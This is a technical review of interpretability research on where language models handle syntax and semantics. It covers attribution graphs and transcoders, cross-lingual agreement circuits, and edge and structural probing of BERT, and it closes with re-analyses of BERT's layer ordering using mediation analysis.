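The directions $v_i$ are the features, $f_i(x)$ is how active each one is, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of $x$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues gave the autoencoder 64 times as many features as $x$ has dimensions. Training penalises both the error and the total activity, so only a few features are active on any token. Superposition makes this decomposition plausible, because it implies that the model's vectors are sums of a few directions out of many. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance, and Marks and colleagues kept them in their circuits as separate nodes.

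They then measured how much each feature affects the choice of verb. The direct method is activation patching, which replaces an internal value with its value from another run, here on a sentence with a plural subject instead of a singular one. Since there are too many features to patch one by one, they estimated the effects from gradients. Fewer than 100 nodes, including both features and errors, explained most of the model's performance on agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because a single error node can contain a lot of information, and removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

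For sentences like the one about the athlete, Marks and colleagues manually examined an 86-node circuit and found two pathways. In one, features in the embeddings and MLP layers detect the subject's grammatical number and promote matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the boundary of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move the number information to the end of that phrase, where the verb should come next. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance. It proceeds from words to phrase structure to the choice of verb, and all of these steps are syntactic.

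*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) traced subject-verb agreement through the 18 layers of Gemma 2B by patching activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects. In the early layers, the prediction depended on the vector at the subject noun. In the fourteenth layer, one attention head wrote the subject's number into the vector at the last token, always along the same direction. A neuron in that layer's MLP read this direction and promoted plural verbs when its value was positive and singular verbs when it was negative. MLPs in the remaining layers strengthened the effect.

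The same head and neuron also handled subject-verb agreement in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the direction they had found in English to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, which switched the predicted verb to the plural. Subtracting it on sentences with plural subjects switched the verb to the singular. Heads in two related models had the same role, in the twentieth of 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B and the twenty-third of 28 in Gemma 7B.

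All three heads lie 77% to 82% of the way up the stack, which fits poorly with the claim that lower layers capture syntax. The conflict is smaller if "capture" means that the information is readable. A noun's form usually shows its number, so this information can be present from the embeddings onwards, but only much later layers move it to the position where the model predicts the verb.

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) compared 29 languages in six models from five families. They patched one attention head at a time and recorded which heads restored the correct verb form. The models used similar heads for languages that mark person and number on the verb. The heads used for languages without such marking were less similar to these. English fell in between, and resembled the inflecting languages more in the third person singular, where its verbs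 do change. Shared heads also tended to attend to the same parts of the prompt across languages. But the prompts asked for a conjugation ("Conjugation of the verb… in present tense"), so some of these heads may be used more for grammar exercises than for ordinary reading. *The Same but Different*, a 2025 study of English and Chinese, also reports shared circuits where the two languages use the same grammatical process.

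The exact list of components in such a circuit is less reliable than its general function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 agreement circuits from five models, using nouns of different frequencies and several random samples of sentences. On average, the circuits kept 90% to 94% of their model's accuracy. Yet circuits from different samples of the same kind of sentence differed in their connections about as much as circuits from nouns of different frequencies. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing methods also introduce error by assuming that a circuit is the same at every token position. In an agreement circuit, a component can matter at the subject and be irrelevant at the verb.

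### From transcoders to attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder shows which features a vector contains but not how an MLP layer computed them. A transcoder fills this gap. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, an autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, while a transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and imitates its output:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

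Each feature reads the residual stream through one vector, its encoder, and writes to it through another, its decoder $d_i$. It is still uncertain how well transcoders reconstruct a layer compared with autoencoders. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites one comparison in which transcoders did as well or better on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, and another in which they did worse on all six layers tested in Gemma 2 2B.

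Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a version at the AI company Anthropic in which a feature reads at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

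They trained these cross-layer transcoders, with up to 30 million features, on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. When the features replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model, its most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

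Half is too low for studying individual predictions, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement for each prompt and draw its computation as a graph:

1. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation scales, and hold these fixed.
2. They replace the MLP layers with transcoder features and add an error term at each token and layer, equal to whatever the features fail to reconstruct. The corrected model now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
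3. They draw a node for every active feature, token embedding, error term and likely next token, and compute the direct effect of each node on every later one.
4. They remove nodes and connections with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.

The result is an attribution graph. With the attention patterns and scales fixed and features in place of MLPs, everything between two features is linear. For a feature that writes to only one layer, the effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

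$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; e_t^\top J\, d_s$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ its decoder, $e_t$ the target's encoder and $J$ the fixed linear map between the two places in the residual stream. Suppose a feature for Marie Curie has activation 2 at "Curie". A head at "from" attends to "Curie" with weight 0.8 and copies the feature's direction unchanged, and the target feature reads that direction with weight 0.5. The effect by this route is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. The effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input before its activation function applies, so the graph accounts for that input completely, although some of it may come from error terms.

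In one example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for producing that word's first letter in the right position, which then promote "DAG".

A cross-layer feature in these graphs can represent work that the original model does over many layers, so its depth needs careful interpretation. In an analogy about capitals and countries, single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. This simplifies the graph but places the whole chain where the information first appears. If the original model has a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen one another over several layers, the graph also hides that loop.

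### The opposite of "small" in three languages

The Anthropic team used attribution graphs to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" when the prompt is in English, French or Chinese. The graphs were similar in all three languages and had three main ingredients:

- Early features at the word for "small" represent small size.
- Features in the first few layers at the last token identify the language of the prompt.
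- Features in the middle layers at the last token represent the task of finding an opposite.

These lead to features for largeness that several languages share, and then to features that produce the word in the required language.

The team tested each ingredient by replacing it. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in all three languages. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced opposites of "hot". Replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer. These experiments show that the three ingredients have separate effects. But the first replacement needed features at six times their normal strength, so it doesn't show that the model normally gets from task to answer by this route alone.

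The features are only partly shared across languages. Of the 27 features in the groups the team labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to remain in all three simplified graphs. The shared features for largeness often have stronger direct effects on English words than on words in other languages, which depend more on separate output features.

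To see how general the pattern is, the team compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. Features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle overlapped much more. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar arrangement in models trained on different mixtures of languages, with nearly identical internal representations across languages and language-specific processing in the later layers.

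This sequence runs from the words of the input, through features shared between languages, to the words of the output. It fits the first half of the claim about layers fairly well, since the model has to get from word forms to more abstract features. It fits the second half less well, because the highest layers return to the vocabulary of one language. But a feature can be shared between languages without representing meaning. For example, the direction for the subject's number in Gemma 2B works in both English and Spanish, and it is grammatical. The overlap between translations therefore shows how much a layer depends on the language, but not whether the features in the middle layers represent syntax or semantics.

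### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why a head attended to the first token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the direct effects in such a graph are exact but exclude any influence that features have on the attention patterns. In the case just described, the step from the idea of an opposite to the idea of largeness seems to work mainly by changing where heads attend, so the graph does not show the central operation. The graph also cannot explain how a model completes "Aunt" with "Sally" after an earlier "Aunt Sally". It shows that the first "Sally" affects the prediction of the second, but not how the model matches the two occurrences of "Aunt", which the analysis of induction heads had already explained in 2021.

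Error terms are the other large gap, because they affect later nodes but receive no connections, so any route traced back to one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues measure the effect of these errors with a replacement score, the share of the influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through no error term. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with single-layer ones. In a jailbreak attempt that scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse.

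Even a graph with small errors may describe a different mechanism from the model's own. The correction in step 2 guarantees the right output only on the unchanged prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues changed the activations in both the corrected replacement and the original model, the two responded similarly one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew with each layer. They therefore treat the graphs as sources of hypotheses to test on the original model. The graphs also contain only active features, so if a familiar name matters because it switches off features for declining to answer, those features will not appear.

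### Attempts to explain attention

The missing attention patterns have a natural mathematical treatment. If the vectors at two tokens are sums of features, with activations $a_s$ at the first token and $b_t$ at the second, the attention score between them is a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_{s,\,t} a_s\, b_t\; d_s^\top W_{QK}\, d_t$$

Ameisen and colleagues foresaw two difficulties with this approach. If each token has a hundred active features, a single attention score involves 10,000 feature pairs. Several heads may also share the work of attending to one token, so that no head can be understood alone. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) took up the idea in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to attribution graphs.

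Other studies look for a few directions that account for most of the attention score. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) searches for low-dimensional signals from earlier components that cause a head to attend to a given token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small subspaces in which queries and keys match, including some for semantic categories. It also shows how much of a score its features leave unexplained, so a reader can tell when an account of a head is incomplete.

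*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead simplified the attention itself, by training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to few tokens. Explaining 90% of the effects in an attribution graph then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. However, these graphs describe the retrained model, whose heads may divide the computation differently from those of ordinary GPT-2.

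Progress on the error terms has been slower. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers instead of fixing it for each layer. With the same total number of features per token, this raised the replacement score by an average of 0.04 over 100 prompts.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let other researchers generate attribution graphs for open models. Several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since published joint replications and extensions on Neuronpedia. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds a graph to explain a probe's score instead of the next token, and traces which earlier features make a concept readable from the residual stream.

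## Trained probes on BERT: which layers reveal which linguistic labels

Attribution graphs explain one prediction at a time. Probes give coarser results, but researchers can train them on thousands of labelled sentences and use them to compare all of a model's layers on one scale. Much of the evidence that transformers handle syntax before semantics comes from several groups that did this with BERT in 2019 and 2020.

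### How edge probing works

Tenney and colleagues used a method called edge probing. An overlapping team, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, had designed it a little earlier so that one kind of probe could handle many kinds of label. Each example consists of one or two spans of text and the correct label. For coreference in "Marie Curie said she came from Poland", the spans are "Marie Curie" and "she", and the label is that they refer to the same person. A part-of-speech example needs only one word. The probe works as follows:

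1. BERT processes the whole sentence and produces a vector for each token.
2. The probe takes the vectors inside each span and combines them into a single span vector, using weights that it learns.
3. It joins the span vectors end to end and passes them through a small network with two layers, which gives a probability for every possible label.

Training changes only the probe. BERT's own weights stay frozen, because BERT might otherwise rearrange its internal vectors to suit the task.

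The probe receives only the vectors for the spans, so anything it picks up about the rest of the sentence must already be in the vectors for "Marie Curie" and "she". But it doesn't have to find the spans itself. In the dependency task, the input already pairs "she" with "came", the word it depends on, and the probe only has to label "she" as the subject. A high score therefore doesn't mean that these vectors are enough to parse a sentence from scratch.

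All eight tasks (the six labels of the classical pipeline, plus proto-roles and relation classification) use the same score, F1. If $P$ is the share of the probe's labels that are correct and $R$ the share of the correct labels that it finds, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Part of any probe's score comes from the words alone. "Marie" and "she" agree in gender, so a probe could often link them without any context. Edge probing therefore includes a baseline probe that receives only the embeddings. In their earlier paper, Tenney and colleagues found that models with context beat this baseline clearly on syntax but only by a comparatively small amount on semantics, so there is less improvement to locate within the layers for semantic tasks. Coreference was partly an exception, since the 24-layer BERT-large scored 7.4 points higher on it than ELMo.

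### Two measures of depth

To assign each task a depth, Tenney and colleagues defined two measures. The first comes from a probe that can use every layer at once. For token $i$, it receives a weighted sum of the vectors from all $L$ layers and the embeddings:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)}\, h_i^{(\ell)}$$

The probe learns the weights $s^{(\ell)}$, which are positive and sum to one, along with an overall scale $\gamma$. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

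$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$$

In a three-layer model with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 at layers 0 to 3, the centre of gravity would be 0 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.0.

The second measure requires a series of probes. One receives only the embeddings, the next receives the embeddings and layer 1, and so on until the last receives everything. Because each probe has access to all the earlier layers, its score should rise only if the new layer makes something easier to read. Probes on single layers couldn't show this, since information about a span may lie in several layers and a higher layer may discard some of it. With $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ for the gain in F1 when layer $\ell$ becomes available, the expected layer is

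$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Here is an example with invented scores:

| Layers available | F1 | Gain | Layer × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | | |
| 0–1 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–2 | 86 | 6 | 12 |
| 0–3 | 90 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | | 20 | 34 |

The expected layer is 34/20 = 1.7. This is roughly the average layer at which the probe first gets an example right, among those it gets right with the help of context. The interpretation is approximate because F1 is not an average over examples.

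The calculation leaves out the 70 points available from the embeddings and the 10 points that no probe gained. The result also doesn't depend on the total size of the gains. Scores of 88, 89, 89.6 and 90 would give the same expected layer of 1.7, although context would then hardly matter. A falling score also distorts the result. If the four scores were 70, 80, 90 and 86, the loss at layer 3 would count as a negative gain and lower the expected layer from 1.5 to about 1.1. Tenney and colleagues saw scores fall in the last one or two layers, which they attributed to overfitting, where a probe learns accidental features of its training examples.

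### The order in BERT

In BERT-large, both measures gave the same order: parts of speech first, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The general order was the same in the 12-layer BERT-base, with each task at about the same relative depth. Later re-analyses found that such results depend on the length of the spans and the choice of probe.

Named entities are harder to place in the sequence. The paper's abstract lists them after parsing and before semantic roles, but its results section leaves them out of the order. The probe could label many entities correctly using context from the first layer, which makes the expected layer low, but it needed much higher layers for others. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the late gains may involve fine distinctions, such as whether a name refers to a government or some other organisation.

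Proto-roles and relation classification don't have a clear position either. Their scores rose gradually across nearly all 24 layers, and the probes weighted the layers almost equally. Equal weights on the embeddings and 24 layers give a centre of gravity of 12, the same as putting all the weight on layer 12, so Tenney and colleagues also report how far each task's weights depart from an even spread. The weights were generally concentrated on a few layers for syntactic tasks but not for semantic ones. It is unclear whether BERT represents these semantic properties poorly or they are inherently hard to localise.

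The two measures also emphasize different layers. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since shallow statistics are enough to guess the labels of many examples. The weights tended to peak at or just above the last layer that still improved the score. The expected layer therefore mostly reflects easy examples, while the centre of gravity is influenced more by layers that help with hard ones.

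The results are therefore better evidence for an order of tasks than for a division between lower and higher layers. Based on the gains, most of the semantic examples that context resolves can be resolved in the lower third of the model. Much of the useful syntactic information is around the middle or above it, based on the weights.

Tenney and colleagues also applied the first measure to ELMo. The first of its two LSTM layers received the most weight on every task, including the semantic ones. This doesn't conflict with Peters and colleagues' finding that the second layer was slightly better for word sense, because Tenney and colleagues didn't test word sense. But it suggests that the original contrast between ELMo's layers was not a general one between syntax and meaning.

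### Revised labels

Individual sentences can follow a different order from the average over thousands of sentences. To look for such differences, Tenney and colleagues followed the probes' outputs through BERT-base, layer by layer. Most examples were uninformative (89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct from the embeddings), so they selected sentences in which the probes' predictions had been uncertain for more than one label.

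In the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", "toronto" refers to a baseball team. In BERT's lower layers, the entity probe labelled it as a place. In higher layers, the semantic role probe identified it as the thing that someone "smoked", and the entity label then changed to an organisation. In this example, the more basic entity label was corrected only after the semantic role had been identified.

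Another sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "China Today" is a television network. The probes first labelled "today" as a common noun, a date and an expression of time. They then relabelled it as a proper noun, then as an organisation, and finally as the agent of "blacked out". The labels changed in the usual order, but here each change corrected an earlier label.

Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT can use higher-level information to revise lower-level decisions. Their examples are consistent with that, but each label came from a separately trained probe, and the order in which the labels change does not show that one change caused another. In the Toronto sentence, "playoffs" could have led to both the semantic role and the reading of "Toronto" as a team.

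### Dutch and multilingual BERT

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the analysis on Dutch text with two 12-layer models, BERTje (trained on Dutch) and multilingual BERT (trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages). They found roughly the same order as in English for parts of speech, dependencies, named entities and coreference. They took the English order to place entities before dependencies, but Tenney and colleagues' abstract gives the reverse. Their entity results are weak evidence for any ordering, because accuracy stayed between 97.9% and 99.1%.

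In both models, the weights peaked between layers 5 and 9 and then declined. De Vries and colleagues suggest that BERT has to turn its general representations back into particular words near the top, since it is trained to fill in missing words. The weights always peaked earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje. The researchers speculate that multilingual BERT's large vocabulary and many languages force it to start this conversion sooner.

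They also examined parts of speech more closely, using probes on single layers. With 13 probes for each model (one on the embeddings and one on each layer), all 26 probes were correct on 85% of the test words. The remaining 1,720 words showed that different tags follow different courses:

- For most closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, scores rose over the first six layers and then stayed level.
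- Nouns and proper nouns reached their best scores quickly, while verbs kept improving for longer.
- Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the upper layers.

BERTje's probes correctly tagged "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") as an adjective in the lowest layers, mistook it for a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and tagged it correctly again in the layers above. De Vries and colleagues point out that the word resembles a name in some ways, so the middle layers may have grouped it by meaning. If a word's tag can change like this between layers, assigning parts of speech to one layer is a considerable simplification. The agreement with English is useful evidence that the order isn't peculiar to one model, though Dutch is closely related to English.

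### Probes on a single sentence vector

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah's *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (2019) is often cited alongside the study by Tenney and colleagues from the same year. Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT-base has surface features in its bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. They trained classifiers on ten tasks about whole sentences, using the vector of a special token that BERT's software adds at the start of each text. This vector can include information from all the words.

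| Task | Group | Best layer (of 12) | Accuracy there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence | Surface | 3 | 96.2 |
| Which word the sentence contains | Surface | 4 | 69.8 |
| Depth of the parse tree | Syntax | 6 | 41.3 |
| Sequence of the largest constituents | Syntax | 7 | 84.1 |
| Disturbed word order | Syntax | 9 | 87.0 |
| Number of the subject | Semantics | 6 | 88.1 |
| Number of the object | Semantics | 7 | 82.2 |
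| Tense | Semantics | 9 | 90.0 |
| Two clauses in the wrong order | Semantics | 9 | 78.7 |
| Noun or verb replaced at random | Semantics | 12 | 65.2 |

The surface tasks peak first, but the syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks all peak at layer 6, 7 or 9. Only the detection of a randomly replaced word, which plausibly depends on whether the sentence makes sense, peaks higher. The grouping is also debatable, since the number of the subject counts as semantic here even though subject-verb agreement, a standard test of syntax, depends on it. In these results, surface features are separated much more clearly from everything else than syntax is from semantics.

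The classifier uses only the vector of one special token, so a low score in the lowest layers may mean only that attention has not yet moved the information to that token. At layer 1, for example, the classifier could identify which word a sentence contained only 24.9% of the time, although every word's identity is available in its own vector.

Jawahar and colleagues ran the same tests on a BERT with random weights. At layer 12, probes predicted sentence length with about 91% accuracy on the random model, compared with 69.5% on the trained one. Training evidently causes BERT to lose some simple information as it gains more complex kinds, which is one reason a probe can do worse at a higher layer.

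In a separate test, the researchers examined short phrases without training a classifier. They built a vector for each phrase from its first and last tokens, sorted the vectors into ten clusters, and measured how well the clusters matched the types of phrase. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score fell from 0.38 at layer 1 to 0.16 at layer 11. This suggests that syntax appears early, but the clusters in the lowest layers may partly reflect vocabulary, because those layers stay closest to the words themselves and many phrases have a telltale first word, such as "to" in "to demonstrate".

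Subject-verb agreement separates the two better, because relying on a nearby noun can give the wrong answer. Jawahar and colleagues hid the verb and trained a classifier on the vector at its position to predict whether it should be singular or plural. With no other noun in between, the score was already 90.9% at layer 1 and reached 95.7% at layer 8. With one intervening noun of the opposite number, it rose from 40.4% at layer 1 to 75.7% at layer 8. With four such nouns, the best score was 48.9%, at layer 9, no better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Harder cases thus depend on layers about two thirds of the way up or higher, not far below the relative depth of the heads that carry a subject's number in the Gemma models. BERT's middle layers may represent the correct link between subject and verb in most sentences, but this classifier could not recover it reliably when many such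 nouns intervened.

Finally, they tried to reconstruct each layer's sentence vector from word embeddings and the words' positions. In the first four layers, using each word's place in the linear sequence gave the closest reconstruction. From layer 5 upwards, using its place in the parse tree was more accurate, with errors 5% to 15% lower than for the best linear scheme. The advantage is modest, but random trees did worse than real ones in all of these layers.

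### Whole parse trees

Edge probing tests one link at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a layer contains a sentence's entire dependency tree. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. A companion post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The chef, not the store, was out of food, so "chef" is one link from "was" in the tree, while "store" is four links away despite being next to "was" in the sentence.

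The probe is a single matrix $B$, which transforms all the vectors in the same way. Training chooses $B$ so that the squared distance between two transformed vectors comes as close as possible to the distance between the words in the tree:

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \;\approx\; d_{\text{tree}}(w_i, w_j)$$

To turn the predicted distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning connect all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance. They score the tree by the percentage of links that also appear in the correct tree, ignoring direction and type.

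| Vectors | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| Every word linked to its neighbour, without a probe | 48.9 |
| The same word vectors passed through a random LSTM layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The first row shows that informative vectors alone aren't enough for the probe to learn to parse. The third is a stricter comparison, because even an untrained network mixes in some information about neighbouring words, but BERT still does better by more than 20 points. A second matrix was trained so that the length of a word's vector gives the word's depth in the tree. In BERT-large, it identified the root of the sentence about 90% of the time.

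Giving the probe more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve its results, so the syntax tree takes up a small subspace of BERT's vectors, which have 768 or 1,024 dimensions. A later paper, *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, found that such probes get some of their accuracy from word meanings, because words that often occur together are also likely to be syntactically linked. In one comparison where the probes could not use meaning, BERT still led a simple baseline by 20.4 points, so meaning can't account for the whole result.

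Layer 7 of 12 and layer 15 of 24 are both about 60% of the way up. If "capturing" syntax means that the whole tree can be read from one layer, BERT captures it slightly above the middle. This is compatible with the early gains Tenney and colleagues found, because naming the type of a given link is much easier than placing every word in a tree.

*Derivational Probing* (2025) combines the tree-distance probe with the expected layer to find the order in which the parts of a tree appear. In "The concert caused a major stir", the small units are the phrases "The concert" and "a major stir", and the large structure is the links from "caused" to "concert" and "stir". For each part, the study measures how many correct links the probe gains as more layers become available. It uses 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia and treats an automatic parser's trees as correct.

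In BERT-base and BERT-large, the large structure had a higher expected layer than the small units in all four sentence types tested. BERT therefore seems to build syntax from the bottom up, joining words into phrases before it connects the phrases to the main verb. In the middle layers, part of the progression from simple to complex thus takes place within syntax. In GPT-2, a decoder, both kinds of structure appeared at about the same depth.

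The same study makes a less convincing claim about timing. It tested subject-verb agreement on sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and compared the cases in which BERT preferred the correct verb with those in which it didn't. In the failures, the large structure tended to appear too early in BERT-base and too late in BERT-large. The study infers that there is an optimal time for connecting subject and verb. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because one model failed on only 16 of 1,000 examples and the other on 17, and the two sets of failures showed opposite tendencies.

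### Evidence from attention and vector length

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested the 144 attention heads of BERT-base without training a classifier. For each word, they checked whether the other word a head attended to most stood in a given relation to it. They compared the head's accuracy with that of the best guess at a fixed distance, such as always choosing the next word.

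| Relation | Layer of the best head (of 12) | Accuracy (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 8 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 8 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | 4 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition and its object | 9 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and verb | 8 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 4 | 70.4 | 70.2 |

Some heads follow one relation closely, but none covers syntax as a whole. The best head over all relations was right 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Clark and colleagues then trained a probe on the attention weights of all the heads, along with fixed word vectors, and it attached 77% of words to the right governing word. The same probe got only 30% when every part of BERT except its embeddings had random weights. This shows that the heads jointly track much of English syntax, but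 the probe pools every layer, so it can't identify which layers are responsible.

BERT's best head for coreference, in layer 5, picked out an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based system. Matching the main word of each mention scored 52%. On pronouns, where such matching helps less, the head scored 64% and matching scored 47%. The best coreference head is therefore in an earlier layer than the best heads for subjects, direct objects and determiners, the reverse of the order that Tenney and colleagues found. Both findings can be true, since a head in layer 5 could make a first link that later layers refine until a probe can read it easily. But it is hard to see how coreference could depend on a completed parse if a head in layer 5 already does this well.

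Much of BERT's attention follows none of these relations. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention goes to the separator token that marks the end of each text. Clark and colleagues found that changing this attention would barely affect the output. They suggest that heads attend to the separator when their usual relation is absent, much as heads in decoders attend to the first token. Heads that attend to the next or previous word are more common in the lower layers. This fits a progression from local to wider context, but doesn't require one from syntax to meaning.

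Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) avoid trained probes in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* because a probe might learn a property itself instead of finding it in the model. They compare the direction of one token's vector with the lengths of all the others. In the early layers of BERT and four decoders, vectors that point in a similar direction to that of a function word such as "the" tend to be short, and this pattern weakens in higher layers. They interpret the pattern as a sign of early syntax, but function words form a short, fixed list, so a model can separate them from other words by their identity alone.

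Liu and colleagues also replaced the vectors of such tokens with zeros in versions of BERT fine-tuned for particular tasks. Doing this in early layers cut part-of-speech accuracy from 91% to below 10% and largely spared semantic tasks, while removing a different group of tokens in late layers had the opposite effect. This is more direct evidence than a correlation, but part of the contrast may come from the tasks themselves. Tagging requires an answer for every token, including the erased ones, while a few content words are often enough to judge whether a review is positive. Fine-tuning may also have changed what each layer does, a problem Tenney and colleagues avoided by freezing BERT.

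## Re-analyses of the BERT ordering

The order that Tenney and colleagues found in BERT might come from the model, the test sentences, or the probes. Several groups have tried to separate these possibilities, mostly by repeating the measurements with one factor held constant.

### Context length

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, repeated the analysis on BERT-base with seven of the eight tasks, leaving out parts of speech. They confirmed the findings but disputed the explanation. Reading the order as a pipeline requires assuming that a label's depth depends on whether it is syntactic or semantic. But labels also differ in how many words they cover, and a label that links distant words may need more layers regardless of its kind.

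Slobodkin and colleagues define context length as the number of tokens from the start of the first span to the end of the last. In "Marie Curie said she came from Poland", it is 4 for the coreference between "Marie Curie" and "she", and 2 for the dependency between "she" and "came". For a named entity, which has a single span, it is the length of the name. They first computed each task's expected layer from short examples only, then gradually added longer ones. As they did, the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification.

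Next, they sorted each task's test examples by length into bins three tokens wide, such as 3–5 and 6–8, and put the longest examples in one last bin. With narrower bins, some would have held less than 1% of the examples. They trained each probe once, on examples of every length, and split only the test data. This saves computing time, but a probe's results on rare lengths then depend on what it learned mostly from common ones.

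An example with invented expected layers shows why the bins matter:

| Task | Short spans | Long spans |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 4 | 6 |
| Dependencies | 3 | 5 |

Dependencies come one layer earlier than entities in both bins. But if the test data contain only short entities and long dependencies, the expected layers are 4 and 5, and dependencies appear to come later. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It can also happen with less extreme data. If 90% of the entities are short and 80% of the dependencies are long, the averages are

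$$0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 6 = 4.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 5 = 4.6$$

Slobodkin and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every length range, but dependencies of nine or more tokens had a higher one than entities of three to five. Semantic roles likewise came later than constituents in every range, but very short roles came earlier than long constituents. The second reversal matters more for the claim about layers, because constituents are clearly syntactic and semantic roles are not.

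To compare tasks on equal terms, they used mediation analysis, a method from causal statistics. A mediator is a variable that carries part of one thing's effect on another. Here the task affects the context length, which in turn affects the expected layer. The natural direct effect is the difference that remains when both tasks have the same mix of lengths:

$$\mathrm{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \big[\bar{E}_\Delta(t_2, c) - \bar{E}_\Delta(t_1, c)\big]\, P(c \mid t_1)$$

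The sum runs over the length bins $c$, and $P(c \mid t_1)$ is the share of the first task's examples in each bin. In the invented example, with entities as the first task, the sum is 0.9 × (3 − 4) + 0.1 × (5 − 6) = −1. Dependencies therefore come one layer earlier than entities, although they come 0.4 layers later in the plain averages.

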